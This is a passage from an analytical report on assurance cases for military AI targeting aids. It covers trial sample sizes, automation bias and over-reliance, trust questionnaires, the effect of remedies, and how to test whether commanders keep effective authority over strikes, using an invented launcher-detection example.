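Suppose the team wants to claim that analysts accept fewer than 1% of wrong flags, which is much stricter than the 13% threshold. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance that analysts would reject all of n wrong flags would be 0.99 to the power n. For 95% confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

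The trial therefore needs 299 wrong flags, and analysts must reject every one. If they accept one, the team needs 473 in total to make the same claim.

The aid wrongly flags 38 of every 1,000 vehicles, so it would have to scan about 7,900 vehicles to produce 299 wrong flags. It would raise about 650 flags in total, which would take nearly 22 hours to work through at two minutes each. That is manageable if several analysts share the work.

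Sharing the work among analysts creates a statistical problem, because decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar. A careless analyst will accept many more wrong flags than a careful one, so the team learns less from 30 decisions by one person than from one decision by each of 30 people. The usual correction is to divide the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person.

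With ten analysts, 30 wrong flags each and an invented correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 300 decisions count as only about 77 independent ones. If the analysts reject every wrong flag, the team can claim a wrongful acceptance rate below 1 − 0.05^(1/77), or about 3.8%. Treating all 300 decisions as independent would lower that bound to about 1%. Richard and colleagues similarly warn that, in tests of AI agents, correlated errors can make results look more certain than they are, even if the average is usable.

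The table shows what other designs would achieve with the same correlation, if analysts accept no wrong flags at all.

| Analysts | Wrong flags each | Total decisions | Equivalent independent decisions | Highest rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 97 | 3.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 39 | 30 | 1,170 | 300 | Just under 1% |

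Giving ten analysts ten times as many images barely lowers the limit, whereas spreading the original 300 wrong flags over three times as many analysts halves it. With this correlation, no trial with fewer than 30 analysts could support the 1% claim, however many images they looked at. Helmer and colleagues say that testers can get tens of participants at best for most systems, so 1% is about the strongest claim a team could hope to support.

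The 13% threshold is much easier to demonstrate. The ten analysts could accept about 18 of the 300 wrong flags, or 6%, and the team could still be 95% confident that the true rate was below 13%. The acceptance rate in the trial therefore has to be no more than about half the limit the team claims.

These calculations are approximate. They depend on the correlation and on the variety of the images, and the team may not know either. If no analyst accepts a wrong flag, the results don't differ between analysts, so the team can't estimate the correlation from them and needs a figure from an earlier or harder trial. If all ten analysts see the same 30 wrong flags, the team has learned about only 30 of the aid's mistakes, and the aid's next mistakes may be harder to spot.

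### Why planted errors make people more watchful

An aid that produces fewer wrong flags is harder to test. If the developer cut wrong flags from 38 to 2 per 1,000 vehicles, the aid would have to scan about 150,000 vehicles to produce 299 wrong flags. Planting extra wrong flags would shorten the test, but it would overstate how well analysts will perform in service, because people find rare things less reliably than common ones.

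Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search. Caruso and colleagues report that miss rates can rise from 10% to 30–40% when only the frequency of targets changes. In a simulated baggage search that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible. The main cause seems to be a shift in criterion, meaning that people who rarely see a target want more evidence before they report one.

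An analyst reviewing flags needs to find the wrong ones. Nearly half of the current aid's flags are wrong, so planting a few more for a trial would probably make little difference. With the improved aid, only 2 flags in 47 would be wrong. If the team planted enough wrong flags to raise that to half, it would be testing analysts who expect mistakes, even though mistakes would be rare in their actual work.

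Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planting directly. They had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When they added displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Their later experiments suggest that planting works by making targets seem more common, and that it helps mainly with targets that resemble the planted ones. They also mention a study in which people detected more overall when a camera was recording them, so analysts may perform better in a trial than in normal work, even without planted errors.

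It is uncertain how far this applies to the launcher aid, because looking for a T is a different task from judging whether a box is wrong. Caruso and colleagues also describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which low prevalence biased people towards missing targets only when they received feedback. Analysts may never learn whether a flag was right, so the effect could be weaker for them. The trial should at least give them the same feedback they would get in service.

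Adding reviewers may not prevent missed targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced errors. But in one experiment where 10% of cases contained targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling increased the misses because the majority was usually wrong when a target was present.

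A team can still plant errors if it measures the distortion they cause. It could give some analysts wrong flags at the rate expected in service and others at a higher rate, then compare how often each group wrongly accepts them. It could also spread a few planted flags over weeks of ordinary work. Airports in many countries do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds images of guns and explosives to X-rays of real bags. With the launcher aid, the team would need a reliable way to stop any planted flag that an analyst accepts from reaching a commander.

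Planted errors also need to look like real ones. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a medical trial in which a simulated AI system gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure over-reliance without making people distrust the system. They put the wrong advice in borderline cases to make it believable. The launcher aid's team could instead use mistakes that the model has made, including implausible ones.

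### Recent military trials

Smith and colleagues ran the most useful recent trial for this purpose. They recruited 41 active-duty military personnel with formal training in undersea threat detection and analysed the results of 36. Each person did four sessions of up to three hours during about 24 hours awake. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, giving right and wrong cues at rates that matched equipment in service. Detection accuracy with the software stayed steady as people tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

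This is good evidence that researchers can test trained crews under realistic fatigue. It does not show that the software protected people from the effects of fatigue, because nobody worked without the software when they were most tired. Each set of images also contained only five objects of the main target type, so one miss lowered a person's hit rate by 20 percentage points. For security reasons, Smith and colleagues could not publish how often the software was wrong, so the results are hard to apply to other equipment.

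An aid that produces many false alarms may leave operators performing worse than they would without it. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports that, in an earlier simulated trial of mine detection, people were worse at distinguishing mines from other objects with an aid that had a high false-alarm rate than with no aid.

DASH-2, one of the US Air Force's DASH experiments in 2025, concerned the choice of weapon for a target. Seven development teams watched crews work without AI and then built tools to help them. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* explains that the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, which is the right comparison. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported initial results in which the machines made recommendations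 in less than 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews alone. But The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that some of the options were bad or nonsensical and that people had to catch them. More options mean more checking, and an assurance case would need to state how many bad ones the crews let through.

DASH-3 compared AI tools from six companies with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. The comparison favors the AI because the 97% is for only the best of six tools, and that tool's developers had reformatted all the briefing data to suit it.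 The people were working outside their normal training with unclassified data they were not used to, and one was a fairly junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Breaking Defense does not give the number of participants, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the 48%.

The result also does not show what staff would do with the 3% of plans that were invalid. At that rate, a trial in which officers approved plans from this tool would need about 10,000 plans to include 299 invalid ones. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why, and future DASH experiments could easily do this.

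### Testing with users from the start

Testing usually comes late in a project, when changes are difficult. Under JSP 912, the design is largely frozen by the acceptance stage, and any alteration has to go through formal change control. If the launcher aid's team discovers only then that analysts never open the radar image, it will probably add another training slide instead of moving the image next to the box, which it could have done a year earlier.

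Helmer and colleagues argue for testing with users throughout a system's life, and for treating the people as part of the system. They point out that a system whose AI is 95% reliable can perform worse than one whose AI is 90% reliable if people find its mistakes harder to correct. In a hypothetical case where people correct 20% of the first system's errors and 70% of the second's, 4% of the first system's outputs remain wrong, compared with 3% of the second's. A buyer who compared only the AI models would therefore choose the worse system.

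Early tests can be small. Before the model exists, a team can show five analysts a mock-up with simulated flags, which is enough to reveal a confusing display but not to support a claim about error rates. The large trial should come once the design has settled, and its participants should be serving analysts with normal training who work normal shifts, not developers or the unit's best volunteers. The team needs to test again when the software, task or setting changes. Michael Boardman of Dstl told the Seoul session that this retesting might have to happen quickly and in the theatre of operations.

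Operator performance can be quantified even though analysts differ from each other and the same analyst differs from one night to the next. The sample-size calculation already accounts for differences between people. If those differences raise the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3, the trial with ten analysts counts as only 31 independent decisions, and a perfect score supports a limit of 9% instead of 3.8%. If this weaker claim is not useful, the case should not rely on human review to control the risk.

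An assurance case can depend on a specific level of operator performance even if it doesn't state one. For example, a case that relies on analysts to keep wrong nominations below 5 per 1,000 vehicles requires them to accept no more than 13% of wrong flags. If nobody tests this, the 13% figure is a guess.

The objection is more convincing for conditions that no trial can reproduce. Researchers can keep people awake for 24 hours, and the Air Force deliberately put the DASH-3 participants under pressure, but nobody in a trial believes that a missed launcher will kill their friends. The team should test in the hardest conditions it can ethically create and aim to beat the pass mark by a comfortable margin. No formula sets that margin, so the risk owner has to judge it. The case should also list the conditions that the team could not test.

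## How should the case treat operators' trust in the system?

An assurance case should not count operators' trust in a system as evidence that the system is safe. An analyst who trusts the launcher aid completely will accept every flag, and so will report every fuel truck that the aid mistakes for a launcher. Distrust is no safer, because an analyst who ignores the aid will miss launchers that it found. The case should instead support the claim that operators accept the system's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones.

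A trial of operator performance can test this claim if the testers know which outputs were wrong. A survey of operators' attitudes is cheaper, so a project team may be tempted to use one instead.

### Trust, over-reliance and under-use

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is something people do. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) reviews several definitions of trust, including an influential one from John Lee and Katrina See (2004), who define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

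Lee and See also identified three grounds for trusting a machine. An analyst might trust the launcher aid because it was right all week (performance), because the way it works seems to suit the job (process), or because its designers meant it to help analysts (purpose). All three can be sensible grounds, but the analyst cannot tell from them whether the flag on the screen is correct.

Calibrated trust must match the system's reliability in each situation. Suppose nine in ten of the aid's flags are right in open desert, but only three in ten are right under camouflage nets (invented figures). A calibrated analyst would check the flags under nets much more carefully. An analyst who trusted the aid equally everywhere would waste time checking flags in the desert and accept too many wrong flags on trucks under nets. The rates alone don't show which of the netted vehicles are trucks.

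In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Smith and colleagues used the same terms to score their sonar operators. Automation bias is a form of misuse, and *What is Human in Judgment?* divides it into errors of commission and omission. An analyst commits an error of commission by accepting a truck that the aid wrongly flagged, and an error of omission by overlooking a launcher because the aid did not flag it.

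A related problem is complacency, where people monitor a system less closely than they should. Complacency is hard to notice while the system is right, and more accurate systems may make it worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

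A more accurate aid can still be safer, even if analysts catch none of its wrong flags. If the developer cut the launcher aid's wrong flags from 38 to 2 per 1,000 vehicles, analysts who accepted both would make 2 wrong nominations, compared with 8 for unhurried analysts using the current version. But the team would need to measure again how many wrong flags analysts catch.

Under-use can follow a period of over-reliance. Horowitz (2026) describes how users first treat a new technology as a complete solution and stop looking for errors, which can later reverse into a "trust gap". Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, explain that early disappointments can make people distrust a technology even as it improves. An analyst who was embarrassed by the launcher aid's first version may still ignore a much better third version.

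Operators may fail to act on a system's output for reasons other than distrust. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. But the captain's large displays did not show the altitude that Aegis had recorded, so he had no chance to distrust it. Training the crew to trust Aegis more would probably have helped less than a better display.

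### Scoring reliance from four counts

Each reviewed output is either right or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it, which gives four groups. The table shows how many of the launcher aid's outputs fall into each group before and after the supplier gives the analysts an enthusiastic briefing. The figures are invented, and the aid raises the usual 83 flags per 1,000 vehicles.

| | Before the briefing | After the briefing |
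|---|---|---|
| True flags accepted (correct use) | 36 | 43 |
| True flags rejected (under-use) | 9 | 2 |
| False flags accepted (automation bias) | 8 | 23 |
| False flags rejected (correct rejection) | 30 | 15 |
| Average agreement with "I trust the aid" (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.8 |

After the briefing, analysts make fewer correct decisions, 58 instead of 66. They accept more true flags (96%, up from 80%), but also far more false ones (61%, up from 21%). The briefing still looks like a success on the questionnaire and in the log, where the number of accepted flags rose from 44 to 66.

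A simple score for discrimination is the share of right outputs that operators accept minus the share of wrong outputs they accept. Here it falls from 59 points to 35. An operator who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero, and one who tosses a coin averages zero. The score is easier to explain to a risk owner than d′, but like d′ it ignores the consequences of each kind of mistake. The case should therefore report both rates and set a limit for each. Using the invented pass marks for the analysts' trial, the claim could be that analysts accept at least 95% of true flags and no more than 13% of false ones in every condition the case covers.

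The questionnaire doesn't reveal the problem because it collects one opinion about the aid as a whole. Many questionnaires are even more general and cover AI rather than a particular system. McGrath and colleagues describe a model by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir that separates a person's general tendency to trust automation from the trust they feel in particular circumstances and the trust they learn from using a system. A survey about AI in general mostly measures the general tendency, which an analyst had before seeing the launcher aid.

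Developers can also raise trust without improving the system's performance. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which human-like qualities and language that suits people helped to predict trust in AI, alongside performance and reliability. Operators might therefore give a friendlier chatbot a higher trust score even if its error rate is the same.

A team shouldn't use trust questionnaires as evidence for a safety claim, but the questionnaires still have some use. If analysts' trust in the aid suddenly falls, they may have found an unreported fault, or they may be about to stop using the aid. The team should investigate both possibilities.

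### How often people follow wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 people in total. Each person answered seven puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, with a short rationale either way.

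People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its wrong answer 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". People overruled the chatbot and got the puzzle right 20% of the time, and overruled it but were still wrong 7% of the time.

In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to one solved 71% when it was set to answer correctly and about 32% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They were also 12 percentage points more confident than people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

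The table applies the discrimination score to the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
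| 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

People followed the wrong answers nearly as often as the right ones unless they were paid and given feedback. When they had only 30 seconds, they followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, but the difference between the timed and untimed groups could be due to chance.

A military team shouldn't use the 73% as an estimate for its own operators. The figure covers only the puzzles on which people chose to ask for help, and they may have asked more often when they were stuck. The chatbot's wrong answers were also ones that people tend to reach on their own. The launcher aid's worst mistakes, such as taking a long truck under a net for a launcher, are of this kind, but its sillier ones are not.

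In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw distinguishes showing people a ready-made AI answer from letting them decide whether to consult a live assistant. The launcher aid is closer to the ready-made answer, because it draws its box whether or not the analyst wants one. An intelligence chatbot is closer to the optional live assistant in Shaw and Nave's experiment. The trial for each system should present the AI's advice as operators will receive it in service.

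There is much less research on military tasks. Early tests of a decision aid for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance. Horowitz and Kahn ran a far larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

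Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to depend on how much people knew about it, and their results fitted this theory. People with the least background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little more tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could turn sceptics into over-confident users, but the experiment compared different people and did not follow the same people as they learned. There were also few real experts at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

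### Do military samples behave differently?

In May 2025, *What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the survey group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

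These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for factors such as age and background in AI. The choice of denominator would matter even more for a highly accurate system. If the improved launcher aid raised 47 flags, 2 of them wrong, and analysts accepted both wrong ones, a developer could report that automation bias affected only 4% of flags, even though the analysts had caught none of the errors.

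The cadets scored almost the same as the public on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Shaw and Nave, however, found that more trusting people were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. A team may therefore learn nothing about reliance from a trust questionnaire, or a high score may be a sign that operators are more likely to follow wrong advice.

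*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that the cadets' training led to their better results, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was hardly better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have a good reason to take advice. The comparison adjusted for practice scores and sex, but the groups also differed in nationality, and the public had taken part three years earlier.

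The experiment's figures are not good evidence that under-use is common, though it may well be. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of the 516 rounds and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. More likely, the count includes cadets who were already right, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. The paper describes keeping only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but 516 is roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so this filter does not seem to have removed anything.

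Cadets also differ from serving analysts. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The sonar trial by Smith and colleagues used active-duty personnel, so it is a better guide to military operators, but its results are hard to apply to other equipment.

Results from civilians are still useful as defeaters. They show that intelligent people often follow wrong advice, so a claim that trained staff will not do so needs evidence. The rates cannot be applied to trained staff, because they ranged from 8% for cadets to 73% for people solving puzzles with a chatbot, and the experiments differed in too many ways to explain the gap.

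### Do the proposed remedies work?

Explanations seem most likely to help operators spot an AI system's mistakes when they give the operator something to check. If the launcher aid reports "launch rail visible at the rear", the analyst can look at the rear of the vehicle, whereas "resembles known launchers" adds nothing to what the box already shows.

According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the most effective designs get people to think critically about the AI's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, every answer came with a rationale, and people still followed most of the wrong ones. No group saw answers without rationales, so the experiments can't show whether the rationales helped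 or did harm. The launcher aid's team could settle the question for its own analysts by giving explanations to only half of them.

Confidence displays have a different weakness, which is that operators may believe them. In the aircraft experiment, some participants read that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing", while others read that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). Comparable members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

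The cadets' response was reasonable, but they calibrated their reliance to the adviser's description rather than its actual performance. The experimenters randomly assigned right and wrong advice under both descriptions, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* nevertheless treats the response as a sign of good calibration.

Suppose the launcher aid displays "90% confidence" beside flags of which only 60% are true (invented figures). An analyst who has learned to use the display properly will accept too many of these flags. The case therefore needs technical evidence that about nine in ten flags marked "90%" are true in the conditions where analysts will use the aid. It also needs a trial to show that analysts check low-confidence flags more carefully.

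Training on the system's failures has better support, though the evidence is indirect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They overruled 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

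Shaw and Nave's experiment combined feedback with payment, so it does not show which of them worked. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports another experiment, with a model that was usually wrong on the questions it received. People answered 27% correctly without the AI and 9% with it. Payment raised accuracy with the AI to only 16%. Feedback may therefore have been the more important part of Shaw and Nave's method, but the two experiments used different questions and models.

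Analysts get little feedback in service, but training can easily provide it. An instructor can show them 50 old flags, including netted trucks, and reveal the answer after each one. On a real shift, they may never find out what was under the net. A team that relies on such training should test analysts weeks later, without feedback, to see whether the improvement lasts. It should also measure how many true flags they reject, in case the training has made them distrust flags in general.

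Even excellent training can't fully make up for a poor interface. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends consistent design, particularly for systems that will receive upgrades. If a red box means "high confidence" in one version of the launcher aid and "check this" in the next, experienced analysts may be the most likely to misread it.

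Another remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This protects the first judgement from the AI's influence and gives the organisation an ongoing measure of how well analysts perform without help. It is less clear whether it improves the final decision. Everyone in the aircraft experiment had to answer first, so there is no comparison group. The low rates of following wrong advice might be partly due to this step, but they might equally be due to the task.

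The medical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed suggest that people who answer before seeing the AI's advice can still trust it too much or too little. All the doctors answered first. Wrong advice still misled the endoscopists, and doctors in four other studies usually kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. Having to answer first may make people defend their answer.

It would also take a lot of analysts' time with the launcher aid. An analyst who receives only flagged vehicles knows that the aid has flagged each one, even if the box is hidden, so the team would have to mix in vehicles that the aid did not flag. Adding one of these for every flag would double the queue from 83 images to 166. At two minutes each, the work would grow from under three hours to over five and a half. That might be worthwhile for flags near schools or hospitals, but a commander who wants speed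 is unlikely to accept it for every flag.

A team can choose any of these remedies, but it should not treat a remedy's presence as evidence that it works. For example, rather than stating only that the aid displays explanations, the case should include a testable claim about their effect, such as "Analysts accept fewer false flags with explanations than without them, and no fewer true ones."

### Who or what should operators trust?

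Experiments on trust usually study one person with one machine, but military operators work with colleagues and under orders, often for months. Three proposals cover trust more broadly. They suggest different claims for the assurance case, but none provides evidence for those claims.

McGrath and colleagues propose a framework for trust in teams of people and AI. It keeps the usual three sources of trust (the person, the technology and the setting) and adds how the team works together over time. The framework is useful for an assurance case mainly because it considers time. An analyst may rely on the system very differently in the sixth month, after a long run of correct flags, than in the first week, so a trial with newly trained analysts would support a claim about the first week only. The framework covers how trust develops and how to manage it, but a team would still have to count accepted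 and rejected outputs to find out whether the trust was justified.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests treating people who work with opaque, autonomous systems as handlers, like those who work with dogs. A dog handler has to know what the dog can do and when it is likely to fail, but does not need to understand how its brain works. The handler is also responsible for what happens when the dog is put to work. Wood argues that treating people as handlers makes responsibility clearer than treating them merely as "users" does.

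Wood also objects to rating a system on a single scale of trustworthiness. Drawing on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A weapon may hit vehicles reliably but take no account of the civilians beside them, and another may strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint. Trust also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers could reasonably distrust a drone that suits a unit in a conventional war. A claim that the launcher aid is "trustworthy" should therefore specify what analysts trust it to do, because they may have good reason to trust it to find long vehicles but none to trust it to notice a playground.

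Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Unlike a dog, the launcher aid can change overnight with a software update, and a fault in it affects every unit that uses it, not just one handler. The most useful idea to borrow is that knowledge of the particular system matters. An organisation could approve each analyst to work with a specific version of the aid and test them again when the version changes. Wood also hopes that people will eventually see such systems as collaborators. That is more worrying for an analyst whose job is to reject false flags, because people may find it harder to overrule a colleague than a tool. His argument is philosophical, so it can't show whether handlers would make fewer mistakes than users.

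In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) look beyond the operator. They identify five things that people need to trust: the purpose of the AI, its inputs, its process, its outputs and the organisation around it. They call the organisation the "most difficult, and arguably most critical" of these, and argue that armed forces must change their structures, training and careers to use AI well.

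Balis and O'Neill's evidence comes from published work and interviews, not from experiments that compare the five, so it can't establish that the organisation matters most. They also want AI to be adopted effectively in command, and their paper builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a company that sells defence technology. Trust that helps an organisation adopt AI may not help an analyst reject a false flag.

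The claim is still worth taking seriously because organisations control many of the things that affect reliance, including feedback, rewards and the time available. CSET includes Patriot and Aegis in a case study on organisational policies and procedures, and the Army had trained Patriot's operators to trust the software. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an AI system more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from senior officers' decisions rather than an individual's automation bias.

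Suppose analysts using the launcher aid must clear 30 flags an hour and write a paragraph for each flag they reject, but not for those they accept. An analyst might suspect that a flag is wrong but accept it anyway because rejecting it takes longer. This could happen even if a questionnaire showed that the analysts' trust was perfectly calibrated, and another course on automation bias wouldn't change it.

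The team can test for this by running the trial twice with similar groups of analysts, once under the real rules and once with no hourly target and equal paperwork for both answers. If analysts accept 60% of false flags in the first run and 20% in the second (invented figures), the rules cause most of the problem. The case then needs a claim about workload and paperwork, and someone with the power to change them should be responsible for supporting it.

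## How can the case show that commanders keep real authority?

A commander who signs an order has formal authority over what follows, but has effective authority only if they could have decided otherwise. A project team can document formal authority with an organisation chart and a log of approvals. Effective authority is harder to show because it depends on the conditions under which the commander decides.

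Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports what witnesses told a congressional human rights commission in September. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. In many situations, she said, the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

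Commanders can also lose authority before anyone asks for their approval. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) argues that a decision is the output of a process, and compares an AI system in that process to an ingredient that changes a dish before it is served. In the invented example, hurried analysts using the launcher aid nominate 66 of 1,000 vehicles, made up of 43 launchers and 23 other vehicles. The commander can reject any of the 66, but never sees the seven launchers that the aid or the analysts missed, and so cannot choose one of them instead.

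People who want a human in the loop often imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged an apparent American missile launch to be a false alarm and chose not to report it. Keating (2026) uses him as an example in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* but argues that having such a person in place does not remove the dangers. Petrov clearly could have decided otherwise, but his good judgement is not evidence about the next officer, who may have less time or more pressure to agree.

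### Five conditions that a trial can test

A team can test effective authority by splitting it into five conditions: enough information, enough time, a usable alternative, the power to stop, and a record of who decided. The table gives a claim and a test for each condition, using invented figures for the launcher aid.

| Condition | Claim about the commander | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can see the date of each image, the sources behind each nomination and whether the aid raised it | Plant nominations based on old images and count how many the commander questions |
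| Time | Has at least three minutes for each nomination at the busiest expected rate | Time the decisions in a full-speed exercise |
| Alternative | Can order a second look and get the result within 20 minutes | Request second looks during the exercise and time them |
| Power to stop | Can get a stop order to the weapon's crew while they can still obey it | Issue stop orders without warning and time them |
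| Record | Can be identified later as the person who decided, along with what they knew | Ask an outsider to reconstruct old decisions picked at random |

The information a commander needs includes data the system lacks and cannot get. The New Indian Express' *AI cannot provide a moral buffer in war decisions* describes a scenario from Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of India's army staff. A sensor detects movement in an area where only enemy troops should be, and the system recommends a strike. The commander pauses to ask what information the system is missing. In this scenario, civilians are evacuating through the area. The commander can find this out only if someone at headquarters is tracking evacuations and the commander can reach them quickly.

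To have real authority, a commander needs a usable alternative to the recommended strike, not just a "reject" button. If the only drone that could take a second look is on another task, the commander can only strike now or let a possible launcher go. Many commanders would strike, and the log would record the strike as a free decision.

A commander's power to stop a strike depends on how quickly the order reaches the crew. Suppose a missile takes six minutes to reach its target and the crew can divert it until one minute before impact. If a stop order takes four minutes to pass through two headquarters, the commander has only one minute after launch to change their mind. If a third headquarters added two minutes, the commander could not stop the strike after launch, even though nobody's formal authority would have changed.

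A record also has to identify the decisions made before the final approval, such as who set the pace and who chose the area, and someone has to review it. At the September hearing, Amnesty International's Amanda Klasing said that the US military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians. Military Times also reports that a Pentagon inspector general found in May that funding had ended for a platform that managed civilian harm data, and that a senior committee on the subject had stopped meeting.

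A commander could have all five and still approve everything. The team should test whether decisions change when the facts do. It could give several commanders the same nominations, but include a recent report of families sheltering beside the target in half of the copies. If commanders approve the strike equally often with and without the report, they are not using their authority, even if they had plenty of time to read the report.

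### The commander's hour

If the 66 nominations reach the commander in an hour, and the commander does nothing else, each one gets about 55 seconds. A proper check might take three minutes: 40 seconds to study the image, 60 to check its date and read a second source, 50 to look at what surrounds the vehicle, and 30 to compare the vehicle's position with a map of protected sites. Checking all 66 would then take 198 minutes.

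The commander can therefore properly check 20 nominations in the hour, leaving 46. If nominations keep arriving at the same rate, after four hours there will be 184 in the queue, and a new one will wait more than nine hours. A real launcher could easily have moved by then. In practice, the commander will probably approve most of them after a glance.

One fix is to add people. Four officers with authority to approve strikes could share the work, and each would be busy for about 50 minutes of every hour. But a headquarters may not have four such officers to spare, and delegating the authority to someone more junior changes who is responsible.

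Unhurried analysts make 51 nominations instead of 66, but checking 51 would still take over two and a half hours. The main benefit of giving analysts more time would be that far fewer of their nominations are wrong.

The commander could also spend more time on the nominations where a mistake would be worst. Suppose 12 of the 66 vehicles are near homes, schools or hospitals. Checking those properly takes 36 minutes and leaves about 27 seconds for each of the other 54. This plan is sensible if somebody can sort the nominations correctly, but the Minab school would have gone in the wrong group because its label was out of date. The case would need a claim that the sorting is accurate, with its own evidence.

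Each of these arrangements can be tested, whereas "the commander approves every strike" would be true under any of them, and even if the commander had only 55 seconds for each strike. The claim should also cover the busiest few minutes of the hour, because an average can mislead. If ten nominations arrive within five minutes, the commander has 30 seconds for each.

### Control during the action or before it

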